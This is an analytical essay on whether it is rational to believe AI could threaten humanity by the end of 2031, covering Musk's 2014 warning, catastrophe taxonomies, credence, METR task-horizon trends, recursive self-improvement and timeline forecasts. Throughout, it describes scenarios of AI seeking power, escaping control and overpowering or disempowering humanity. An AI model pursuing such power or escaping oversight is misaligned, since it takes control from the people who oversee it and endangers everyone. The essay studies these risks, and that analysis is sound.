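# Is it rational to believe that AI could threaten humanity within five years?

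## What the claim says and the argument for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers call either outcome an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) traces worry about this risk to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate people, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. By 2026, researchers at the leading AI laboratories were saying in public that AI could kill everyone within a decade or less. A five-year version of the claim, counted from December 2026, covers the period to the end of 2031.

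Whether it is rational to believe that AI could threaten humanity within five years depends on what the claim means, and warnings with short deadlines have tended to be vague about that. One well-known warning is now twelve years old, so its deadlines have passed and its wording can be examined.

### Musk's comment of November 2014

In mid-November 2014, a comment by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, appeared on Edge.org, a site where scientists and writers discuss ideas. The comment was posted below *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). The essay called talk of AI as an existential threat a silly way of expressing anxiety about technology, and named Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among the people spreading it.

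Musk wrote that progress in AI, excluding narrow AI that does a single job, was close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had no idea how fast it was. He predicted that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". He said the leading companies recognised the danger and believed that they could control "digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet, but that it remained to be seen whether they could.

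The comment disappeared within minutes. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote it but said he had meant to email it to Edge's founder, John Brockman, not publish it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. A screenshot and several transcriptions survive, but the transcriptions differ slightly. The one in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" where others have only "artificial intelligence", and includes a sentence in which Musk calls himself "normally super pro technology". Newspapers therefore treated a private note as a public prediction, though people don't write private notes expecting them to be scored later.

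None of the versions mentions robots, but Business Insider reported the comment under the headline *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*, and Bustle said Musk believed killer robots could appear in that time. TechRadar's headline, *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years*, did not mention robots. The robots probably came from how reporters were already covering Musk. At a Vanity Fair event that October, he had said he worried about a machine engaged in recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better). The machine's "utility function", the measure of success it works towards, might happen to be bad for humanity. His example was a program that concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of humans. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, introduced these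 remarks with HAL 9000, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix*. Business Insider retold the spam example as a warning about robots.

The Edge page itself contained a second source of confusion. Brockman's introduction referred readers to John Markoff's front-page article in the *New York Times* that week, "Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill". The article was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. These are literally killer robots, but they don't need general intelligence, let alone superintelligence (AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work), and they can kill people without threatening humanity. "Killer robots within five years" was therefore a much safer prediction than the one Musk seems to have had in mind.

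Musk's five-year window closed in November 2019 and his ten-year window in November 2024. If he meant an existential catastrophe, he was plainly wrong. If he meant any serious harm in which AI had a part, he was right; *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) mentions pedestrians killed by self-driving cars. Nearly all the cases worth arguing about fall between those readings. Readers noticed this at once in a discussion on the forum LessWrong at the time, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. The original poster observed that many disasters were possible between the 2010 "flash crash", a brief plunge in the American stock market, and a superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. One commenter would have accepted the prediction as true if software eliminated a tenth of all jobs and caused mass unrest, or if it helped black-market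 chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could ban them. Another answered that such problems were ordinary policy matters and beside the point. Years later someone declared the prediction wrong, "happily", and was told that the ten-year part was still open.

The word "risk" makes the claim more ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four meanings: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Musk's sentence might mean that the dangerous event would happen within five years, or only that the danger would begin by then. The risk of an avalanche, for example, begins with the first heavy snow and can pass without an avalanche. Chuck Bednar, writing for the science news site redOrbit, interpreted the sentence as predicting a negative event within the decade. That is a natural paraphrase, but it turns a statement about risk into a statement about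 what will happen.

The comment gave no probability. Ten years later, at the end of October 2024, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that Musk put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10% to 20%. The comment's outer deadline was then about two weeks away, and he evidently thought the bad event had not happened yet. So the fairest assessment is probably that the strong reading failed, the weak one came true trivially, and it is unclear from the text which he meant.

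His claim failed on the strong reading, which is evidence against his judgement of dates. It is weaker evidence against the concern itself, because people who shared that concern did not share his reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that had argued for years that advanced AI was dangerous, replied to the Edge discussion within days. MIRI began by disavowing the idea that AI progress is exponential.

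### Which outcome, by when, through whom, how likely

The most extreme reading of "threaten humanity" is that AI could kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans. "Almost all" could include an event that one person in a hundred survived, which would leave some 80 million people who might well rebuild. Extinction and the collapse of civilisation are therefore better treated as distinct endpoints, as they are in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

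Permanent disempowerment is another outcome, in which people survive but can never regain control over what happens to them. It need not involve any deaths, and not everyone who expects something like it regards it as a disaster. The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) summarises the new predictions Musk made in July 2026, that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans will no longer be in control in ten. He expects this to come with an "age of amazing abundance". Someone could accept both of his dates and still deny that the result would be an existential catastrophe, because they think the loss of control would be temporary or that life under it would be good.

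A disaster that killed a million people would be large but survivable. It would be among the worst events of the century so far and would kill about one person in eight thousand, but humanity has survived wars and epidemics many times deadlier. Extinction would also kill more than a million people, so it cannot be more probable than a catastrophe of at least that size, and most people who have thought about it consider it much less probable. Someone who says that AI could threaten humanity may be picturing a terrorist with an engineered virus or the end of the species, and the first belief may be much easier to defend. Evidence that AI helps with making viruses directly supports the first belief, but how far it supports the second depends on how much harm a virus can do.

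The claim needs to specify what must happen within five years. One of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, offered as an illustration and not a forecast, shows why. In it, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. In 2030 robots enter the workforce as legal persons and soon outdo people at nearly all remaining work. Humans lose their economic power and, before long, their political power. Solar panels replace farmland because machines need electricity and not food, and most people starve within a few years after the world gives up agriculture, though nobody intends to kill them. These deaths come after the five-year window closes at the end of 2031, but the last moment at which people could have reversed course may well fall inside it. The five-year limit is better applied to that point of no return, because a humanity that can no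 longer save itself has already suffered the catastrophe, even if everyone is still alive.

Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios by cause, asking first whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and a scenario that fits several of these categories goes under the first that applies. The scheme is helpful because it separates the motive from the technology used to kill. In their story about states, armies hand tens of millions of drones to AI control and program them with red lines. Each violation triggers an automatic counterattack that crosses another red line, until the war has killed nearly everyone. AI-controlled weapons carry out the attacks, but the intent to kill came from governments. In another story, governments are fighting robotics companies. When one company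 comes under attack, a different one releases a pathogen, having kept back a vaccine to protect its own staff and to bargain with, but the bargaining fails. In this story, AI is a tool that lets a few people do what formerly took many.

These differences matter when people compare estimates. Bales and colleagues, for example, consider only dangers intrinsic to certain AI systems. They set aside human error and malicious use, though they say those dangers may be at least as great. A reader they persuaded that AI is unlikely to harm people by itself would still know nothing more about the risks from human error or malicious use.

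The strength of the claim is also unclear, because "could" covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who gives extinction by 2031 one chance in a thousand can say that it could happen, and so can someone who thinks it more likely than not. Bales and colleagues describe a similar range of views among theorists, from a vocal group who consider extinction the default result of advanced AI to others who doubt that the danger deserves much attention. They place the philosopher Joe Carlsmith between these groups, since he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. His estimate cannot be applied directly to 2031, because most of the probability may fall between 2031 and 2070.

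The question covers many claims, which need very different amounts of evidence. The one most worth testing is that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by the end of 2031, either on its own or under human direction, is well above what sensible people would ignore. The warnings suggest this version, and it would matter most if true.

### Sudden and gradual routes

Most people who hear this imagine a single terrible event. Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Two examples show how a machine could pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. In the standard one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine with the goal of making paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off, or because their bodies contain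 useful material. In an older one, which she credits to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, a machine seizes the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics.

She proposes an accumulative hypothesis as an alternative, in which the kinds of smaller harms that regulators already deal with, such as manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and economic disruption, build up and worsen one another. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which individually do little. Under this hypothesis, a local failure grows as it spreads through connected systems, and each round leaves institutions less able to absorb the next, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Her thought experiment follows this process through economic, political and military systems to a world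 where citizens can no longer tell real records from forgeries and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

She sets that world in 2040, which suggests that most gradual scenarios would have to unfold unusually fast to finish by 2031. It does not show that the gradual route is too slow for a five-year window, since she attaches no particular speed to the process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that "gradual" in these debates means gradual compared with an overnight takeover, and may still mean only a few years. The starvation scenario above goes from chatbots writing business letters to robots running the economy in about four years.

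An accumulating catastrophe should be visible as institutions cope worse each year, although people may disagree for a long time about whether AI is to blame. A sudden one might give little warning beyond the growing abilities of AI systems. If nothing seemed wrong in 2030, that would therefore be more reassuring about an accumulating catastrophe than about a sudden one.

### What it means to believe such a thing

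For uncertain matters such as the AI threat, it is more useful to speak of credence than of simply believing or not believing. Credence is how confident a person is in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. To believe something outright is to treat it as settled and reason from it without keeping the alternatives in view. A person can have a high credence in a claim without believing it outright. For example, someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a thousand has a credence of 0.999 that it will lose, but still would not throw it away before the draw.

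The distinction makes it somewhat less strange to ask whether it is rational to believe that AI could threaten humanity within five years. A person whose credence in a catastrophe is 0.05 may believe outright that it *could* happen while expecting that it will not, which is neither contradictory nor hysterical. But the belief that it could happen is only as well founded as the credence it rests on. A person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called "p(doom)", and people who quote theirs often leave out the date and the exact outcome.

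The usual way to find out what credence someone really holds is to offer them a bet, but doomsday is awkward to bet on because the winner would have no use for the money. A participant in the LessWrong thread proposed paying Musk $100 immediately, which Musk could spend before any doomsday. Musk would then owe him an enormous sum if ten years passed without artificial general intelligence. The participant suspected, though, that an extra dollar mattered so little to Musk that even this bet would be a poor test of his sincerity.

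Evidence should change a credence according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 0.02 in a catastrophe by the end of 2031, which is odds of 1 to 49. She then learns something that is three times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as it is if not. Her odds become 3 to 49, and her credence rises to a little under 0.06. A ratio below one should lower her credence. If the news was equally probable either way, the ratio is one and her credence should not change, however alarming the news sounded.

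No existential catastrophe from AI occurred in the ten years after Musk's November 2014 warning. This refutes the claim that one would occur by November 2024, but by itself it is almost no evidence against a claim about the years up to the end of 2031. A disaster in 2030 is compatible with complete calm in 2024, and the likelihood ratio is close to one. The calm counts for more only if it undermines a person's reasons for the later claim. If someone expects catastrophe by 2031 on grounds that would have led an equally careful person in 2014 to expect it by 2024, those grounds have already failed once.

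All of this concerns epistemic rationality, which is about whether a belief fits the evidence, while practical rationality is about whether an action fits the belief and the stakes. A couple who insure their house against fire may think the chance of it burning down is only one in several thousand. Buying the policy is still sensible, because the loss would ruin them and the premium will not, but their prudence is no evidence that a fire is likely. People confuse the two kinds of rationality in both directions when they argue about AI. Some hear that the stakes are infinite, or nearly so, and raise their credence, although the size of a loss is no evidence that it will occur. Others notice that the credence is small and conclude that there is nothing to be done.

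Kasirzadeh's fourth sense of "risk" makes the slide easy because it multiplies probability by severity. In her example, a 1% chance that a language model gives wrong medical advice, with an average liability claim of $500,000, comes to an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. The same figure could describe a rare, expensive mistake or a common, cheap one. Similarly, "AI is a grave risk" may express a high credence in disaster or a low credence in a disaster of the worst kind, and only the first is a claim that disaster is likely.

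### The argument in three premises

The case for the belief can take a simple form.

1. By the end of 2031 there exists AI able to overpower humanity.
2. In that time the AI acts against people, or people use it to that end.
3. It succeeds, because nobody stops it.

If all three premises are true, an existential catastrophe happens within the five-year window. Bales and colleagues divide the argument about AI acting on its own somewhat differently. They ask why AI systems would seek power, why they would obtain it, why this would lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. The three premises cover those questions and add misuse by people and a deadline. The deadline matters a great deal, because each premise might be improbable for 2031 even if it is probable for 2100.

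In the premises, "able" means that the AI has skills and access that would be enough if nobody mounted an effective defence in time. If it meant that the AI would win against every possible defence, the third premise would add nothing to the first. "AI" may be one system or millions of copies working together. An AI can act "against people" without malice, or even an aim that concerns people, as the robots do when they cover the farmland with solar panels.

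Someone who denies the first premise holds that nothing with this ability will exist by the end of 2031. Bales and colleagues give three ways AI systems might gain great power: they might be far more capable than humans at the skills that win power, they might be extremely numerous, or humans might hand power over because the systems are useful. Someone who rejects the premise has to think that none of these, alone or together, will give AI systems this ability within five years. They might think that progress will slow down, that intelligence without factories and soldiers does not amount to power, or only that the necessary systems will arrive later, say, in 2036. Lanier made a more radical objection in 2014. He held that AI in the relevant sense does not exist, and that programs such as automatic translators repackage the unpaid work of millions of human translators.

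Denying the second premise means rejecting both of the possibilities it offers. One is that the systems threaten humanity through misalignment, which is the pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. The other is that a government, company or individual with access to the systems uses them to threaten humanity. If developers can build obedient AI, that addresses the first possibility but perhaps makes the second harder to reject, since an obedient system would also obey people who want to do harm.

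The third premise is false if somebody notices in time and shuts the system down, if other AI systems successfully defend people, or if the attack fails because it is harder than expected. Denying the premise means claiming that any loss of control, in which nobody can correct or stop AI systems, will remain partial or temporary. Great harm could still occur. An attack that killed a million people and then failed would make the third premise false but strongly support the other two.

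Rejecting a premise defeats the argument but does not prove the conclusion false. Kasirzadeh's slow collapse, in which institutions grow too weak to survive an ordinary shock, could happen even if no AI were ever able to overpower anyone. Someone who doubts the first premise therefore has to address that route too in order to rule out catastrophe altogether.

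## Could AI powerful enough to threaten humanity exist by the end of 2031?

The first premise is true only if AI with the skills and access to overpower humanity exists by the end of 2031. No test measures that ability, but researchers can measure how much work AI systems finish without help and how fast that amount is growing. People therefore mostly disagree about whether such trends will last another five years and how closely they relate to the ability to overpower humanity.

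### The length of task that AI can finish

The best-known measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are little use for tracking long trends because new models soon solve nearly all the problems, and the harder set that replaces them has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this. METR combined three sets of tasks and rated each task by how long it takes a human expert. The shortest are 66 fragments of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest include research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the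 time. Task length is always measured in expert time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that would take an expert an hour.

Over the six years to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. For more recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold a year. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, the longest horizon at the time according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

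Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 70 months before the end of 2031. If the doubling time is $d$ months and stays constant, the horizon at the end of the five-year window will be

$$H = 12 \times 2^{70/d} \text{ hours}.$$

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will double ten times by the end of 2031 and reach about 12,300 hours, or six years of work for one expert at 2,000 hours a year. If it doubles every three and a half months, it will double twenty times and reach 12.6 million hours, or 6,300 years of work, which is about what a company of a thousand people does in six years. *METR Time Horizons* also plots an intermediate scenario in which growth returns to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. If the fast trend lasted until then, the horizon at the end of 2031 would be about 17 years of work.

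The doubling time matters most, since halving it multiplies the projected horizon by a thousand. The recent record favours the faster trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best models would have reached a little over three hours a year later, but they reached 12. However, the fast trend has lasted only about two years, and it has depended on spending that cannot multiply indefinitely.

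Success half the time is also a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this earlier model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is nearly eleven times the second, a gap of between three and four doublings. If that ratio stays the same, requiring 80% success delays any given horizon by about two years on the slow trend and one year on the fast. An operation against humanity would have many steps that all have to work, so the stricter standard is probably the relevant one, although a system that can check its work and try again needn't succeed at the first attempt.

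The most doubtful assumption is that software tasks are representative of all other tasks. *METR Time Horizons* warns that the measurements cover only coding, which the laboratories focus on. A machine that could do six years of programming unaided would be an extraordinary engineer and perhaps hacker, but it might still be bad at running a factory or predicting what a frightened government will do.

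METR's tests are also nearing the limit of what they can measure. They include few long tasks because such tasks are expensive to build and validate. The Decoder notes that only 14 samples supported the Claude Opus 4.5 estimate, and METR attributed the estimate's upper limit of over 20 hours to limited data. In May 2026, METR listed a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour figure is therefore one of the last clear measurements, and METR's tests can't show whether the trend has since steepened or flattened.

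### AI that speeds up AI research

Projecting a constant doubling time means assuming that research continues at its present pace. Recursive self-improvement would make powerful AI arrive sooner. It can begin while people still direct the research, so the question is how far it has progressed.

Most published figures on how much work AI does at AI laboratories come from the laboratories themselves, which choose what to count. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects these figures. Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase in November 2026. It also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise,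 correct and approve. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI labour for every human workday.

These figures measure activity, and a lot of code can produce little progress. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the link to research progress is uncertain and that people still choose the research directions. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Research could go much faster if companies let the AI continue without waiting, but the people may be providing judgement that it lacks.

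METR published better evidence on 5 November 2026, in an assessment of Anthropic that followed eleven weeks of access to its staff and internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

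In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found the conclusion inadequately supported and the staff survey behind it weak evidence. METR was also unconvinced by the polls it saw in the autumn. Employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. If a twelvefold gain for individuals goes with a twofold gain for the company, then the polls exaggerate, something other than the speed of the staff limits the research, or, probably, both.

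The assessment has serious weaknesses, most of which METR states itself. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others a roadmap for going faster. That reason is respectable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

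A weaker source, the personal blog post *2027: When AI Starts Building Smarter AI*, reports similar signs at OpenAI and Google. According to the post, OpenAI rated a model it released in November as "High" for AI self-improvement, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was starting to get onto the "RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill".

Even without further acceleration, a doubled pace would fit about ten years of progress at the earlier rate into the five years to the end of 2031. Across METR's range, the figure would be between six and a half and fifteen years.

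### When acceleration sustains itself

More dramatically, the pace could keep rising by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which that would happen. Their model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, rises as the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls; the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has fallen by a factor of 700. Capability, $C$, is how good the resulting models are. Existing efficiency affects the rate of new improvements, $\dot{A}$, directly, because each discovery may make the next one harder or easier, and indirectly, because efficient methods produce capable models, which help with research.

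The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the direct effect, and the product is the loop through AI capability. If their sum exceeds one, the growth rate rises even when the company adds no researchers or chips. If it is below one, growth slows unless the company keeps adding them. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below one, and sustaining the growth rate has taken more and more research.

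To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that a one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the actual increase at 9%, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. The loop was therefore at about 60% of the required strength. If each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, the improvements shrink toward zero and add up to two and a half times the original. Above 100% of the required strength, each improvement would be larger than the last. The researchers call their calculation tentative and find that the return has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

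The 9% estimate appeared in September, less than two months before METR reported the doubling, and Tom Cunningham worked on both. The two findings are compatible. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why, using a quantity like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number they give is above one, improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. More chips and more researchers can speed up progress without raising this number, and a system that has just passed one may look ordinary at first. METR's doubling therefore does not show that the threshold has been crossed, and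 unremarkable benchmark results would not rule it out.

In Burtsev's model, amplification takes time because an improvement helps research only once it is built into a working successor. If the number were two, the extra progress could double at most once per development cycle, however many agents were running. Amplification in the model can also end when the remaining ideas become too hard. Several laboratories that are each below the threshold can together exceed it if they learn from one another, so a measurement inside one company could miss the effect.

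### What could slow it down

Experiments are the most commonly cited bottleneck. An AI researcher with ten times as many ideas must still test them on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, against 10% for final training runs. This limit is less restrictive if clever design can replace much of the testing, but attempts to measure how much it can replace have been inconclusive. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a given speedup in researchers' work produces a smaller speedup in progress because computing also limits progress, though some of his colleagues disagree. A comment on his post describes the strictest case, in which half the work is not coding and coding cannot substitute for it, so even infinitely fast coding only doubles the output.

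The same arithmetic applies to AI development itself. Suppose training a model requires two stages, each using half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needed no computing, the total would fall by only half, and progress would stall until somebody improved the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely. They also warn that AI could become very good at optimising algorithms and other tasks with checkable answers without becoming much better at the work that drives the wider economy. Compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and shortages of electricity or capital might end that growth well before 2031.

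METR looked for limits in algorithms, chips and data and found none likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding changed several times during the investigation. Twelve months is also only about a fifth of the five-year period, so the finding is fair evidence about 2027 but very little evidence about 2030.

Another objection is that AI progress isn't visibly accelerating. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the rate of progress had not kept climbing, and he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that released models alone can support a case for one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the case fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included. Those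 unreleased models are the strongest reason to think Naam's reading is out of date, although outsiders cannot examine them. The evidence favours METR here, but finding the same pattern at a second company would settle the matter much better.

Other critics think there is a limit to what the whole approach can achieve. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text does not acquire the model of the physical world it would need to predict the results of its actions and plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks handle cases resembling their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones, and that fixing this requires explicit symbolic reasoning. If either is right, the first premise depends on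 a new invention, and extrapolating current trends can't predict when that will come.

Both objections have lost some force. By late 2026 the leading systems did far more than complete text. They used tools, and laboratories trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Marcus could fairly reply that mathematicians now combine language models with software that checks proofs line by line, which is the kind of symbolic aid he recommended. But a hybrid system can overpower people as well as a pure neural network can. LeCun's point about the physical world holds up better, because mathematics and programming hardly test it.

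In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has begun to improve parts of its own machinery. He cites AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. But he denies that such examples amount to a self-sustaining process. He compares them to biologists' seventy-year effort to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, which has produced many of the components but not a system in which they keep one another going. He also argues that AI improves by pursuing a target that people supply, and asks what target could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, the major advances in AI that need new ideas will come from people.

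The analogy with life is weaker than it looks, because chemists are still trying to start a process, while AI laboratories already run one in which people and machines together produce better models. The laboratories can replace the human share a little at a time. Klainerman's point about new concepts is harder to answer, but it matters less for this premise than for the idea of a mind superior in every respect, since overpowering people might not require anything as original as general relativity. Impressive proofs don't refute him, because he holds that proving theorems is not the creative core of mathematics. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is consistent with Klainerman's argument, since a person posed the question in 1859. But the proof, if it stands, makes confident claims about the limits of these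 systems look riskier than they did a year ago.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different kind of objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them each happen at their own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Hospitals, power grids and armies have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly, since mistakes there can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think that people can limit AI's power even as its intelligence grows. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, likewise says that enormous inertia in the real world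 will delay complete social change.

This is a strong argument against AI becoming powerful through people gradually handing over farms, factories and armies. Completing that transfer by the end of 2031 would be faster than anything in the history of technology. The argument is weaker against a sudden attack by a few very capable systems, which would need access to computers and some human helpers but not an economy full of robots. It also hardly applies to the AI laboratories, which have adopted AI quickly.

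### The forecasts and what each one predicts

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds explicit models of these feedback loops. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast, and HotNews.ro, citing the Guardian, gives the group's January 2026 forecast. Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. It published the results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

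| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | Superintelligence, much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion" | 2027 |
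| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and two other set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system that passes a harder conversation test and written and coding tests, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |

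The dates differ partly because the forecasts define the milestone differently. Passing the easier Metaculus tests would not make an AI a threat to anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard may be too strict for the first premise, since an AI could be very dangerous even if it were a mediocre architect. The second Metaculus median falls ten months after the window closes, but its forecasters collectively still gave general AI a little less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2031. The expert panel gave AGI (artificial general intelligence, on the definition in the table) an 80% chance of existing before 2100. Combined with the median of 2050, that implies a roughly 40% chance by 2050 and presumably a much lower one by 2031.

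Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that people with similar training and the same data, even in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions. It also found that estimates had moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. One of those surveys, the AI Impacts survey of researchers, has a median of 2047 for machine intelligence. The agreement in direction is informative, but none of these methods yet has a track record in long-range AI forecasting.

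The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much a date can depend on a single estimate. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model, in significant part because it assumed smaller research speedups before that point. In August 2026, the group reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR measured a speedup of about two, and the group titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Mowshowitz disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of an AI in 2027 that can fully automate AI research below 50%, though not far below. He notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates dramatically.

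The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus figures predate METR's November report. That report should shorten the timelines of anyone who assumed AI was barely speeding up research, but it should have less effect on someone whose doubts are about the physical world or slow adoption. Nobody knows yet how much computing power the laboratories can add after 2027, or whether governments or the companies will deliberately slow the work.

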